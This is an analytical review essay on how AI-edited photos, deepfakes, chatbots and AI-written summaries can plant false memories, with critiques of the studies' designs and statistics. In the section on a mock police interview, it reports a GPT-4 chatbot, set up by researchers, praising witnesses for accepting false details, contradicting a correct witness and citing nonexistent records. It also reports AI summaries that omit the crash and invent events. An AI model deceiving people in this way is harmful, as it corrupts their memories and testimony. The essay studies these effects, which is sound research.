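Gillian Murphy, the University College Cork psychologist who led the replication of the mall experiment, has also run most of the experiments comparing deepfakes with text as a source of false memories. In *Deepfake false memories*, Murphy and Flynn (2021) gave 682 people fake news stories as text, text with a photograph, or text with a deepfake video. Participants found the videos convincing, and some reported remembering the events, but the videos did not produce significantly more false memories than text alone.

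In *Face/Off*, Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2023) told 436 people about nonexistent film remakes, such as a version of *The Matrix* with Will Smith as Neo, using either deepfake clips or short descriptions. On average, 49% of people falsely remembered a remake, and many thought it was better than the original film. The descriptions were as effective as the clips at producing false memories.

The study of political scandals that Yildirim cited in October 2026 comes from the same group. In *An average Joe, a laptop, and a dream* (Murphy, Ching and colleagues, 2025), a first-year undergraduate quickly made deepfakes of Irish politicians with easily available tools. The researchers presented the fabricated scandals to 443 people as video, synthetic audio or text. Each participant saw one of these stories between two true ones and reported after each whether they remembered it, according to PsyPost's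 *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*. The deepfakes planted false memories and in some cases reduced people's stated intention to vote for the politician by up to 20%, but they were not consistently more effective than text. Yildirim told Gizmodo's readers that both formats worked but did not mention this comparison. In a follow-up with 300 people, Murphy and colleagues found no lasting effect once they had explained the deception.

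The Journal, an Irish news site, has published figures from what appears to be this experiment or a closely related one. About 23% of people who watched a deepfake falsely remembered the story, compared with 22% of those who read it as text. The text also reduced voting intention more, by 13% compared with 4% for the video.

These results do not prove that video and text are equally effective. If the 443 participants were divided evenly among the three formats, the margin of error for the difference between any two would be nearly 10 percentage points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest advantage for video. The videos also came with a headline and text. Murphy's experiments therefore tested what a video adds to a story that people have already read, and if the text alone produces most of the false memories, the video can add few more. The MIT researchers used edits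 without captions, so people could get a false detail only from the picture.

The wider evidence is also limited. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a 2025 review, found only six studies that compared deepfakes with other forms of misinformation. Two of the six, both by Murphy's group, measured false memories, and neither found deepfakes more effective at creating them. The other four measured how credible people found the material. Two of those found deepfakes more credible than text, and two did not.

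### What AI adds

The MIT experiment had no group that saw pictures edited by hand and none that read the false details in a text. It therefore shows that AI edits mislead people, but not that they mislead people more than other methods do. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication with AI-edited pictures that adds either of these groups.

A comparison of AI-edited and hand-edited still pictures would probably find little difference in their effects. Viewers see only the finished picture, so if a retoucher and an AI tool add the same military vehicle equally well, the two versions should have the same effect. Any difference would come from the quality of the work or from a notice that AI was involved.

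A text group would be more informative. Its members would follow the same procedure, but instead of seeing a second set of pictures they would read short captions, 12 of which would contain a false detail. The experiment would need to be larger than the original, because both methods probably work and the difference between them may be small. With 50 people in each group, researchers would have about a one-in-three chance of detecting a standardized difference of 0.3. For an 80% chance, they would need around 175 in each group.

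AI most clearly provides something new in video, since hardly anyone could animate a photograph realistically by hand. But the MIT experiment provides weak evidence that animation itself added errors, and Murphy's results give no reason to expect a large effect.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues base much of their concern on scale. They argue that earlier experiments required hand-edited pictures and carefully planned interviews, which limited how many people could be misled, and that AI can automate this work. Fakes have indeed become easier to make. Wade needed training in Photoshop before she could make her 20 balloon pictures, while the student in Cork produced videos of politicians with ordinary online tools.

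If a false sentence works about as well as a deepfake, easily made deepfakes give a liar less of an advantage than their realism suggests, because text has always been easier to produce than pictures. The slime experiment suggests a more limited benefit: AI can supply a suitable picture for every false story, and people may "remember" a story more easily with a picture than without one.

The argument from scale is stronger for edits that nobody intends as a lie, such as a tidied-up holiday photograph, because without the AI tool people would usually see an accurate picture, not a false text. In the MIT experiment, edited stills added about one wrong answer for every eight altered pictures. If that rate held outside the laboratory, someone who looked at 80 altered pictures would misremember about ten extra details, and someone who looked at 800 about 100, even if each AI edit were no more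 misleading than one made by hand. The true numbers would probably be lower, because most edits change nothing anyone will later try to remember and people may come to trust photographs less as altered ones become more common.

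## False memories from chatbots and written summaries

In most older experiments with text, researchers wrote the false sentence in advance, and everyone in the misled group read it. A chatbot can respond to each person's answers, and a summarizing tool can make mistakes that nobody planned. The MIT group tested chatbots in two experiments. A team at Georgetown University and the University of Washington later tested AI-written summaries, and researchers in Germany and Finland studied what people remember of their own work with a chatbot.

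### An interview about a robbery

The earlier of the MIT chatbot experiments imitated a police interview. Chan and colleagues, who posted their preprint in August 2024, recruited 200 people through the online service Prolific. Everyone watched two and a half minutes of silent security-camera footage of a real supermarket robbery, then played Pac-Man for the same length of time. What happened next depended on which of four groups of 50 they were in:

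- The control group answered no questions before the memory test.
- The survey group filled in an online form with 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading.
- The scripted-chatbot group answered the same 25 questions in a chat window, where the software moved on after each answer without comment.
- The generative-chatbot group also answered them in a chat window, but OpenAI's model GPT-4 commented on their answers.

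The researchers introduced both chatbots as police chatbots. Each misleading question included a false detail as if it were true, but was about something else. For example, one was about a security camera in front of the store, where the robbers had supposedly left their car. The robbers had come on foot, but someone thinking about cameras may not object to the mention of a car. In the memory test, the researchers then asked, "Did you see the robbers arrive by car?" and counted any degree of "yes" as a false memory.

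| Group | False memories at once | False memories after a week | Gap to control at once | Gap to control after a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% | – | – |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% | 10.8 points | 8.8 points |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% | 16.0 points | 8.0 points |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% | 25.6 points | 16.4 points |

These percentages are shares of the five critical questions, not of people. Users of the generative chatbot had an average of 1.82 false memories out of a possible five, compared with 0.54 in the control group. The preprint sometimes describes 36.4% as the share of users whom the chatbot misled, but that share is probably much larger.

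All three kinds of questioning produced significantly more false memories than no questioning. The generative chatbot also misled people more often than the survey (P = 0.012) and the scripted chatbot (P = 0.040), while the scripted chatbot and the survey did not differ significantly (P = 0.59). Moving the questions into a chat window therefore made little difference, and most of the generative chatbot's extra effect came from its comments. Unlike those for the confidence comparisons in the photograph experiment, these P-values match the overall test statistic only if the researchers corrected them for multiple comparisons.

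The control group is a weaker comparison. The interviews took 10 to 20 minutes, so the control participants, who weren't interviewed, probably took the memory test with a fresher memory of the video. A group that answered 25 questions that weren't misleading would have removed this difference. The comparisons among the three questioned groups don't have this problem.

### The instructions behind the praise

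Chan and colleagues, not GPT-4, came up with the false details and chose to have the chatbot praise people for accepting them. They instructed the model to treat an answer as "in line with the evidence" if it matched either the truth or the false detail. They also encouraged it to confirm events in detail and add observations of its own.

The preprint includes the chatbot's reply to a participant who agreed that there had been a camera. The chatbot called the answer correct, repeated that the robbers had come by car, and said the camera had probably recorded the car and perhaps the robbers' faces. It also praised the participant's attention to detail. Someone who had overlooked the mention of a car in the question would then hear from a supposed police source that the car was important evidence.

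Another participant was not sure that any robber had a tattoo, and none did. The chatbot replied that the answer did not match its records and added, "Only a small percentage of people observed this detail." The participant later reported seeing a tattoo.

Chan and colleagues call sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users, a critical factor in people's confidence in their false memories. Sycophancy fits the exchange about the camera but not the one about the tattoo, since a sycophantic chatbot would have accepted the participant's doubts. Instead, the chatbot seemed to push for a predetermined answer, contradicting a witness who was right and citing records that did not exist.

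The experiment therefore shows what a chatbot can do when its operator sets it up to mislead. It can't show how often an ordinary chatbot would plant a false detail by accident. It also can't show that a chatbot is worse than a suggestive human interviewer, because no group had one.

A useful and easy addition would have been a group with a scripted chatbot that printed "Your answer is in line with the evidence" after every answer. If this chatbot had misled people as often as GPT-4 did, confirmation alone would explain the result, with no added effect from GPT-4's ability to elaborate.

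In *Tell Me What I Missed*, Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied a more natural arrangement, in which the witness asks for help. People watched a short robbery video and wrote down what they recalled with the help of a GPT model, so that the researchers could study how they chose to use it.

### What remained after a week

A week later, 194 of the 200 participants retook the memory test. False memories had nearly doubled in the control group (P = 0.003) and risen in the survey group (P = 0.01), but they had hardly changed in either chatbot group. Chan and colleagues suggest that false memories induced by a chatbot may be more stable.

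I think the table supports a less dramatic reading. Everyone had already taken the memory test, and its questions mentioned a car, a tattoo and a brown hoodie. For the control group, this was the first mention of those details. A week later, some people may have remembered the car from the test and believed they had seen it in the video. Ordinary forgetting would have added more errors. If the test and forgetting together added about 10 percentage points in every group, an unchanged total among users of the generative chatbot would mean that the chatbot's own contribution had shrunk.

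The gaps between the groups fit this account. After a week, the generative chatbot group's lead over the control group had fallen from 25.6 points to 16.4, but was still significant (P = 0.001). No other pair of groups differed significantly at that point, including the generative chatbot and survey groups (P = 0.15). Although the total stayed constant, some people may have lost one false memory and gained another.

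Confidence in false memories followed a similar pattern. Right after the interview, all three questioned groups were more confident than the control group and did not differ significantly from each other. After a week, only the users of the generative chatbot were still more confident than the control group, averaging 1.12 against 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 3. People without false memories apparently counted as zero, so this score partly reflects how many false memories people had. Confidence in true memories was about the same in all four groups at both tests.

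Chan and colleagues also looked for traits that made people easier to mislead. People with more experience of chatbots had fewer false memories, while people with more experience of AI in general had more. The two estimated effects are almost equal in size, so they would nearly cancel out for someone with a lot of both kinds of experience. The two measures probably overlap too much for the analysis to separate their effects well. Neither trust in the chatbot (P = 0.40) nor age (P = 0.29) made a significant difference. The age result is another reason to doubt the photograph experiment's finding that younger people are more susceptible.

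### False details in a conversation about an article

In *Slip Through the Chat*, published in March 2025, much of the same team replaced the interview with a conversation about an article participants had read. The experiment had five groups, each with 36 people according to Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*. After reading the article, one group got nothing further, and the others got an honest summary, a misleading summary, an honest chat or a misleading chat. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o. The memory test had 15 questions, 10 about true information and 5 about false information.

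The blog post *Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?* describes the material. The researchers used articles on shoplifting in Britain, the funding of drug development, and Thai politics after the 2023 election. In a conversation about shoplifting, the misleading chatbot mentioned rumors that government security grants for small shops were a pretext for surveillance, then asked what the participant thought about balancing security and privacy. As with the robbers' car, the false claim was background to a question about something else.

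*Slip Through the Chat* reports that the misleading summary increased false memories and that the misleading conversation increased them significantly more. According to the blog post, people who had a misleading conversation formed false memories at 2.92 times the rate of people who had only read the article. The corresponding ratio in the robbery study was 3.4, but the two studies used different control groups, so the ratios don't show which chatbot was more harmful.

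In a conversation, unlike with a summary, people write replies, may pay attention for longer, and may encounter the same false point more than once. The blog post attributes the difference in false memories to a "social cooperation mode" in which people follow their partner's reasoning. That is possible, but comparing a chat with a summary can't separate this effect from those of repetition or extra time.

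Flam reports, from her interview with Pataranutaporn, that people who received misleading summaries or chats also retained less of the real information and were less confident in what they did retain. Hedrih likewise describes weaker memory of correct information after misleading conversations.

This differs from the robbery study, in which false details did not lower people's confidence in their true memories. The robbery questions misled people about five isolated details, whereas a conversation about an article can change how people see the whole subject. Some participants may also have noticed that the chatbot contradicted the article and begun to doubt both. If so, part of their lower confidence would be sensible caution rather than damage to memory.

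The blog post also emphasizes a finding that better-educated people were slightly more susceptible. Education had no significant effect in either the photograph experiment or the robbery study, so this finding is probably due to chance.

### A crash, a summary and a road sign

The MIT researchers planted all of their false details on purpose. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, posted on 23 September 2026, Sim, Eiger and Kohno first checked what mistakes AI systems make on their own, then tested whether an error in an AI-written summary changes what an eyewitness reports.

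Their experiment closely follows the 1978 traffic-sign experiment. Participants watched a 25-second clip, made with the game *Grand Theft Auto V*, in which a red car reaches an intersection, turns and hits a pedestrian. Some participants saw a stop sign at the intersection and others saw a yield sign. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary that named either the right sign or the wrong one. They then answered 12 two-choice questions, including one about the sign.

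Reports of the study give two sample sizes, 331 and 328. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), 331 people completed both sessions, and 328 remained after the researchers excluded those who had failed attention checks. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) gives only 331.

After an accurate AI-written summary, 83.6% of people chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% after a summary that gave the wrong sign, a drop of 39 percentage points. In the 1978 experiment, a single misleading question lowered accuracy from 75% to 41%, a drop of 34 points. The older experiment used slides and a different schedule, but the similar drops suggest that AI authorship added little or nothing to the effect.

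SmarterArticles points out that 44.8% is worse than a coin toss. But the misled group had around 164 people, which gives a margin of error of nearly 8 points either way, so the true figure could be slightly above 50%.

Suppose that some people remember the sign, some choose whichever sign the summary names, and the rest guess. Under this simple model, the results of 83.6% and 44.8% imply that about 28% remembered the sign, 39% relied on the summary and 33% guessed. The model can't show whether the people who relied on the summary had lost a memory of the real sign or never had one. The question offered a choice between the original sign and the suggested one, the kind of test that McCloskey and Zaragoza criticized in 1985.

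Nearly everyone (96.6%) correctly remembered whether the scene took place by day or at night. But daylight fills the whole picture for 25 seconds, while a viewer watching the car can easily miss a road sign. SmarterArticles therefore goes too far in concluding that people remembered the video but had swapped one piece of it for the version in the text.

### Knowing that AI wrote it

The researchers told some readers that AI had written the summary and others that a person had, but this made no detectable difference to how often the wrong sign misled them. ScholarPeer's *A Misleading AI Summary Can Warp What You Remember* (2026) adds that skeptics of AI misremembered the sign as often as enthusiasts did.

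This result rules out a large benefit from knowing the source, but not a modest one. If the researchers divided the 328 people evenly among the four combinations of label and summary, about 82 people read the misleading summary under each label, and the difference between the labels has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Being told that AI wrote a text is also different from being told that it contains mistakes, so people who think of AI as reliable have no reason to read more carefully because of the label.

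Sim, Eiger and Kohno argue that their result weakens a common safeguard, in which an organization relies on a person to correct the AI's mistakes. Reading a summary can change how someone remembers the event it describes, so even a person who was there may miss its errors. The experiment tested this only indirectly, because participants answered questions about the video and were not asked to look for mistakes in the text. They might have caught more mistakes if they had been asked, particularly if they had written down what they remembered before reading.

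### Errors in real AI summaries

For the other half of the study, the researchers gave the two clips to ChatGPT-5.5 and to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and inexpensive Google model. They asked each model for five summaries of each clip, 20 in all. The prompt required at least 300 words of neutral fact, without speculation. The researchers then compared each summary with a list of 19 key details of the event.

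Each summary contained 7 to 21 mistakes. On average, the summaries left out about 10 of the 19 listed details (51.6%). Only one of the 20 summaries mentioned that the car hit the pedestrian.

| Kind of error | Summaries with at least one |
|---|---|
| Left something out | 20 of 20 |
| Did not mention the collision | 19 of 20 |
| Got a less important detail wrong | 18 of 20 |
| Got a critical detail wrong | 13 of 20 |
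| Added something that was not in the clip | 12 of 20 |

The additions included extra pedestrians, extra vehicles and erratic driving. One summary reported that the pedestrian moved slightly without entering the road.

The length requirement may have made some of these errors worse. Three hundred words is a lot for 25 seconds of simple animation, so a model may add events that did not happen to reach the required length. The length requirement can't explain why the summaries left out the crash, since 300 words leaves plenty of room to mention it. The researchers acknowledge that using a single prompt and 20 summaries limits how far the results generalize. Models also change quickly, so these error rates may not apply to newer ones.

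The two halves of the study are less closely connected than the coverage suggests. According to SmarterArticles, the researchers edited the summaries for the memory experiment, cutting the sentences about details that differed between the two clips and inserting AI-written text from other summaries. The researchers therefore chose which error the AI-written text would introduce. They tested a swapped road sign, whereas the most common fault in the real summaries was omission.

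Omissions may affect memory differently from false details. Few people who watched a car hit a pedestrian would probably forget it because a summary left it out. They would be more likely to notice that the summary was useless. A small wrong detail in an otherwise good summary is probably more dangerous, because nothing prompts the reader to object. The problem could therefore persist as summaries improve, since readers would have more reason to trust the errors that remain.

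### Forgetting who had the idea

People can also misremember their own work with AI when nobody has given them false information. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Memory Gap*, asked 184 people to solve problems such as plastic waste in the ocean. The researchers released the study as a preprint in 2025 and presented it at the CHI conference in April 2026.

Each participant gave five ideas for each of eight problems, each one to three words long, and then wrote a sentence about every idea. They had a chatbot's help with half of the ideas and half of the sentences, in every combination. About a week later, they saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each one, they said whether they had worked on it and whether they had used AI for the idea and for the sentence.

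People remembered the source best when they had come up with the idea and written the sentence themselves. Compared with that, the odds of naming the right source of an idea were 95% lower when the idea had come from AI and the person had written the sentence, and 86% lower when the idea was the person's own and AI had helped with the sentence.

A 95% drop in the odds of being right means a smaller drop in accuracy. Suppose people are right 90% of the time about ideas they developed entirely alone, which is odds of 9 to 1. Cutting those odds by 95% would leave 0.45 to 1, or 31% correct, and cutting them by 86% would leave 56% correct, which would still be a very large effect.

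When AI had helped with both steps, memory was better than the two separate effects would predict, though still worse than for work done alone. Mixed work is probably hardest to remember because its two parts came from different sources. Someone who remembers typing a sentence may infer that the idea was hers too.

Some of the difference could come from guessing. A person who answers "I did that myself" whenever she is unsure will be right about all her unaided work and wrong about the rest, even if her memory is equally poor for both. Zindulka and colleagues checked their results with a computational model of source memory, a type psychologists use to separate remembering from guessing. They also found that people overestimated their own accuracy, by 12% for the source of ideas and 6% for the source of sentences.

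The participants in this study confused sources without being given any misinformation. They had used the chatbot themselves and still lost track of its contribution within a week, which lends some support to the MIT researchers' suspicion that people forget their own photo edits. But edited photographs are a different kind of material, and the study didn't test whether people remember what something looked like before AI changed it.

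### How the experiments compare

The table sets the results with comparable percentages side by side. The photograph experiment is there for scale.

| Source of the false detail | Time from event to false detail | Time from false detail to test | Comparison group | Wrong answers, comparison group | Wrong answers, misled group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Videos of edited pictures | Minutes | Minutes | Saw the originals again | 18.9% | 38.7% |
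| Misleading survey | Minutes | Minutes | No questions | 10.8% | 21.6% |
| Generative chatbot | Minutes | Minutes | No questions | 10.8% | 36.4% |
| Generative chatbot | Minutes | One week | No questions | 20.4% | 36.8% |
| AI-written summary | One to two days | Minutes | Read an accurate summary | 16.4% | 55.2% |

The written summary had the largest effect, but the experiment's design favored a large effect. Participants had to choose between two signs and could not say they were unsure. Their memory of the clip was at least a day old, and the 1978 research found that misleading information has more effect when it comes late and just before the test. The comparison group also read a reminder of the right answer. In the 1978 research, a similar reminder accounted for about a quarter of the gap between groups. Removing a quarter here would leave 29 points, close to the generative chatbot's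 26.

Standardized differences for a single question, all calculated the same way, follow the same order. They are 0.45 for videos of edited pictures, about 0.63 for the generative chatbot and about 0.89 for the summary. These results don't suggest that pictures are especially effective at misleading people, which agrees with the earlier experiments on deepfakes and text.

In the crash experiment, people read the false detail after a day or two and took the test in the same session. The experiment therefore shows that a day-old memory is easily changed, but not that the false memory lasts. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) also left 24 hours between an accurate account of an incident and an AI-generated police report. Of the experiments in the table, only the robbery study tested people again long after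 they had met the false details. By then, the chatbot group still had more false memories than the control group, but the gap had shrunk by about a third.

Comparisons within one experiment are more reliable than comparisons between experiments in the table. The MIT group found in two experiments that a chatbot misled people more than fixed text did. The fixed text was a survey in the first experiment and a summary in the second. Both experiments used chatbots instructed to mislead, and the two teams shared four members. The Georgetown and Washington researchers independently confirmed that AI-written text can distort what people report, but they did not test conversation, so the evidence that chatbots mislead people more than fixed text comes from a single laboratory.

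## Photo editing on phones and whether labels help

People no longer need Photoshop to make edits like those in the MIT experiment. In the Google Photos app, they can remove a stranger from a beach photo by circling him and tapping "Erase". They can also type or say what they want changed. Google suggests changing the background, or adding a party hat or sunglasses.

| Tool in Google Photos | What it does | How Google marks the result |
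|---|---|---|
| Best Take, Add Me | Blend group pictures taken moments apart | "Composite of captured elements" |
| Magic Eraser | Removes people or objects and fills the gap | "Edited with AI tools" |
| Help me edit | Makes changes the user types or says | "Edited with AI tools" |
| Photo to video | Turns a still picture into a short clip | A visible watermark and a hidden one |

Best Take can give everyone in a group picture their best expression. Silicon Republic's *Google Photos increases transparency with new AI label* quotes Google's explanation that the tool blends images "captured close together in time". The tool uses no generative AI, as 9to5Google (2024) points out, but the result doesn't capture a real moment because the smiles, though real, may have happened at different times.

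Photo to video comes closest to the condition that produced the most errors in the MIT experiment. When Google launched the tool, it invited users to imagine a photograph of a parent as a child "smiling back at you" in a six-second clip. Google's help page describes one setting that adds lifelike waving or smiling and another that may add dancing or confetti. It warns that the clips may now include sound and that the results may be inaccurate. The app files each clip under the date it was made, not the date of the photograph, which makes it a little harder to mistake for old film. Thurrott's *Google Photos Upgrades its Photo to Video Tool With Veo 3 Model* reports the two watermarks.

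### Whether the original survives

Google Photos usually keeps the original. According to Google's *Edit your photos*, "Save" applies the changes to the existing picture, and the user can later tap "Revert" to undo them. "Save as copy" leaves the original unchanged and makes a second picture, which can't be reverted. The risk with "Save" is that users may forget they can restore the original, because the edited version replaces it in the album. With "Save as copy", both versions stay visible until someone deletes one.

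Other people have less protection. If the owner of a picture in a shared album edits it and chooses "Save and share", the rest of the family sees the new version. Someone who receives only the edited file by message can't restore the original.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues name Apple Photos and Samsung's Galaxy AI as other apps with built-in tools for altering pictures. Apple's app lets users revert to the original. Samsung launched its generative editor in 2024 with a small visible watermark on the results.

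These details weaken one of the scenarios in the MIT paper. Pataranutaporn and colleagues imagine a filter that automatically deletes a bystander and keeps no original, and they write that Google Photos already has such a feature. But according to Google's help page, the user chooses to erase someone and can undo the edit. People forgetting their own edits is a more realistic worry than a camera secretly removing bystanders.

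### From strangers' pictures to a family album

The MIT participants looked at strangers' photographs for a few seconds each and took the memory test minutes later. Nobody seems to have run the same experiment with AI edits of people's own photographs. The balloon-ride studies used family pictures, but they tested whether people would remember an invented event with an interviewer's help.

The closest research is an interview study by Wu, van den Hoven and colleagues (2026), *I'm happy even though it's not real*. Twelve people in Australia, aged 24 to 56, each brought three photographs that mattered to them, from about one, five and ten years earlier. They edited the pictures with an AI tool that follows typed requests, then talked about the results for about 45 minutes. The study can show how people edit their own photographs, but the researchers did not test anyone's memory, so it cannot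 show how the edits affect what people remember.

The participants made 133 requests, most often to strengthen a mood (29 requests). Only 10 were meant to bring the picture closer to what the person remembered. One woman remembered an unbearably hot day, but her photograph showed an overcast sky, so she had the software add sunshine. If the day was hot and cloudy, she conveyed the heat by adding sunshine that wasn't there, and in ten years she may well say that the sun was out.

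Another woman's birthday picture showed a balloon banner that had partly fallen down. She had the software repair the banner and said the edited picture matched what she saw when she first opened the door, although the software had misspelled "Birthday". She may be right, since a photograph records one instant and she was there for the whole party. The MIT scoring always treats the original picture as the truth, which would make no sense here.

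#### Why the effect could be weaker

People know a lot about their own lives that isn't in the picture, including what the people in it look like, and they can ask others who were there. In the MIT experiment, edits to people produced the highest error rates, but the participants had never met those people. Wu and colleagues asked their participants to rate how realistic each edited picture looked. Edits to faces averaged 2.8 on a scale where 3 meant as real as the original and 5 meant more real. One woman said a changed face was like "looking at another person", and some participants of Asian background disliked the broad, white-toothed smiles the software gave them.

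Edits to surroundings averaged 4.2, so people found these pictures more realistic than the originals. Changes to the weather averaged 4.75, though there were only about four of them. Familiarity therefore seems to protect people against edits to faces much better than against edits to backgrounds. People also feel freer to change backgrounds, and in the MIT experiment these edits more than doubled the error rate.

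Most people also make these edits themselves, which should help them remember what was there before. But participants in a study by Zindulka and colleagues often forgot within a week what a chatbot had contributed.

The software also makes changes that people didn't ask for, and these can mislead even someone who remembers her own request. Seven of the 12 participants noticed that the software had removed something they wanted to keep. One woman asked it to remove the crowd behind her, and it also removed a landmark on the pier, which left her briefly unsure which of two places the picture showed. Another participant asked for an open car door and got a car with the steering wheel on the wrong side for Australia.

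#### Why the effect could be stronger

People may not rely on an edited photograph until years after it was taken. In the 1978 traffic-sign experiments, misleading information had a stronger effect when it came late, after the memory of the event had faded. Edited pictures in an album are similar, because people look at them repeatedly while their memory of the day weakens. Participants in the interview study made slightly more requests for their ten-year-old photographs (48) than for their most recent ones (40), but the difference is too small to mean much.

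Eight of the 12 participants worried that the edits might change what they remember. One said, "I feel like my memory has been altered." Another had once swapped hats with a friend on a trip, and in the study she replaced the friend's hat in the picture with her own. She thought that if the new version stayed on her phone, she might in time forget the swap. This would be forgetting rather than a false memory, because the edited picture would no longer remind her of what happened. An experiment that counts only wrong answers would not detect it.

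The effect is probably largest for people who have no memory of the event, such as someone who was two at the time, because they have nothing to compare with the picture. They would almost inevitably form false memories as the MIT study defines them, though "false beliefs about the family's past" would be a better description.

Editing may also bring back real memories. All 12 participants said they noticed new details or made new associations while they worked. The researchers could not check whether these were accurate, and the balloon-ride studies are a reason for caution, because people in those studies also came up with details after looking closely at a doctored picture and trying to remember.

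A proper test would be slow but not difficult. Participants could supply 24 of their own pictures and write down what they remember of each day. The researchers would choose 12 pictures at random, have participants alter some of them, and alter the rest themselves. Participants would then look at the whole album every month for a year before answering questions about all 24 days. Their answers about the unaltered pictures would show how much people forget anyway, and comparing the two kinds of edit would settle whether it helps to have made the change oneself.

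### The notice in the MIT experiment

Samantha Chan, one of the MIT researchers, has called for a tag on altered pictures. In a comment quoted by MIT News, she suggests wording such as "this was a doctored photo", or a setting for users who want to remember an event "as it was". Every group in her experiment saw a notice that called the second set of pictures AI-enhanced, which was a kind of label.

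Pataranutaporn and colleagues write that they included the label to investigate its effectiveness, and they conclude that passive labels may not be enough. That conclusion is partly sound, since people did make extra errors with a label in front of them. But no group saw the edited pictures without the label, so the experiment can't show whether it had no effect or prevented, say, half of the errors people would otherwise have made.

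The researchers could have told these two possibilities apart by showing the same edited stills, without the label, to another 50 people. With the label, the stills added about 1.5 errors per person. If the label had halved the effect, the unlabeled stills would have added about 3, and a difference that large would very probably show up with 50 people in each group. But if the label prevented only a quarter of the added errors, the researchers would need around 230 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

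The notice was also a poor label. It covered all 24 pictures, although the researchers had altered only 12, so it didn't show which ones to distrust. It was false for the control group. Some people in that group may have begun to doubt genuine details, which would have raised their error count and made the edits look less harmful than they were.

### Warnings before and after misinformation

Psychologists have tested warnings for decades, mostly with misleading texts. In 1982, Edith Greene, Murray Flynn and Elizabeth Loftus found that people resisted false details better if they were warned just before reading the text, but warnings at other times did not help. The people warned just before reading also read more slowly, presumably because they were checking the text against their memory.

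Later studies found late warnings more effective. In 2014, Hartmut Blank and Céline Launay combined 25 studies in which people read misinformation and learned only afterward that some of what they had read was wrong. On average, the warning reduced the misinformation effect to less than half its size. This suggests that many people still remember something of the original, or at least where the false detail came from, and can use that memory when they have a reason to.

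This figure doesn't fit the MIT notice very well. The standardized effect of edited stills was 0.83 with the label. If the label had worked as well as an average late warning, the effect without it would have been over 1.6, about twice the average in the meta-analysis of fifty years of misinformation research. That is possible, but the notice more likely did much less than a good warning does. With a good warning, people are told plainly that the material contains errors, often right before the test, when they can act on it. The MIT participants saw the word "enhanced" and, some minutes later, answered 24 questions that did not mention it.

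A doctored picture can influence people's beliefs even when they know it is doctored. In 2018, Robert Nash showed people pictures of the 2012 Olympic torch relay in London or the 2011 royal wedding, to which he had added protesters and unrest. Some people saw a convincing version, while others saw one with a written disclaimer or an obvious fake. The pictures had small effects on some people's beliefs about the events, and the obvious fakes had about as much effect as the convincing ones. Nash suggested that a picture makes an event easier to imagine and more familiar, whether or not people trust it. Most participants had not attended these public events, so the result may not hold for events people experienced themselves, such as their own weddings.

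Few studies so far have directly tested whether AI labels affect memory. In the crash experiment by Sim, Eiger and Kohno, readers who knew that AI had written the summary were misled about as often as those who didn't. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) studied labels on pictures, but not their effect on memory. Its researchers showed viewers AI-generated faces that a separate group of 169 people had rated for how artificial they looked. Viewers' brain activity and where they first looked did not clearly differ between realistic AI faces and photographs of people.

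Viewers who can't see the difference have to trust the label, so a wrong label is harmful. The researchers therefore stress accuracy, and also argue for labelling human-made pictures. They add that a label's position affects how viewers divide their attention between it and the image. This could either help or harm memory, since a viewer reading the label is looking at neither the added stop sign nor the rest of the picture.

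The most useful label would probably show what changed. If a label states only that AI has edited a holiday picture, the owner has to guess which part to doubt. If the app occasionally showed the original beside the edited version, she would be reminded of the correct detail, much as the MIT control group was when it saw the originals a second time. Wu and colleagues propose something similar, a permanent edit history with side-by-side comparison, plus a question before major changes to old pictures. Neither proposal has been tested in a memory experiment yet.

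### Content Credentials

A label on a screen is easily lost when someone copies or forwards the picture. Content Credentials are an attempt to keep the information with the file. They record where a picture came from and what happened to it, in a format developed by an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). According to Google's *How we're increasing transparency for gen AI content with the C2PA*, such a record can help show whether a picture came from a camera, an editing program or an AI generator.

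A supporting camera creates the record when the user takes the picture, and the camera's maker signs it cryptographically so later tampering can be detected. Each supporting app then adds a signed entry for its edits. If someone changes the picture without updating the record, the signatures no longer match and the viewer gets an error message.

According to Google, its Pixel Camera app attaches a record to every JPEG picture. Google Photos adds to the record if there is one, and starts one if a user makes an AI edit to a picture without one. An ordinary crop of a picture without a record does not start one. This seems reasonable, although cropping can remove a bystander as completely as an eraser tool can.

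To read the record, a user opens the picture, goes to the "About" panel and scrolls to "How this was made". Few people looking through pictures of a birthday will do that. Google also lists some gaps in its help page:

- The web version of Google Photos does not show Content Credentials.
- When a phone is offline, the app does not always sign or maintain them.
- Some other apps store the record on a server instead of in the file, and Google Photos can't read those.
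- Some apps record an edit without indicating whether it involved AI, so the user reads only that the picture "may have been edited by AI tools".

The bigger limitation for memory is that the record's categories, as Google describes them, don't include what a tool added or removed. They cover whether the picture came from a camera and whether someone used AI or other tools on it. A woman who opens the panel ten years later would learn that her beach picture was edited with AI, but not that the edit removed her former boyfriend. Google also cautions that Content Credentials can't establish whether a picture is real or fake.

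Google also uses SynthID, a hidden watermark in the pixels that software can detect. In February 2025, it began adding the watermark to pictures from one of its generative editing tools. Google's *We're bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025) says that some edits may be too small for the watermark, such as a new color for a small flower in the background. Viewers are also unlikely to notice changes that small, and most won't matter, but some edits to a small area of a picture can, such as changing a house number or removing a wedding ring.

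### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes two duties relevant to edited pictures. Companies that provide generative AI must mark its output in a form that machines can detect. People and organizations that use AI to make a deepfake must disclose that they used AI. The Act's definition of a deepfake is broad enough to include a real photograph with convincing AI changes.

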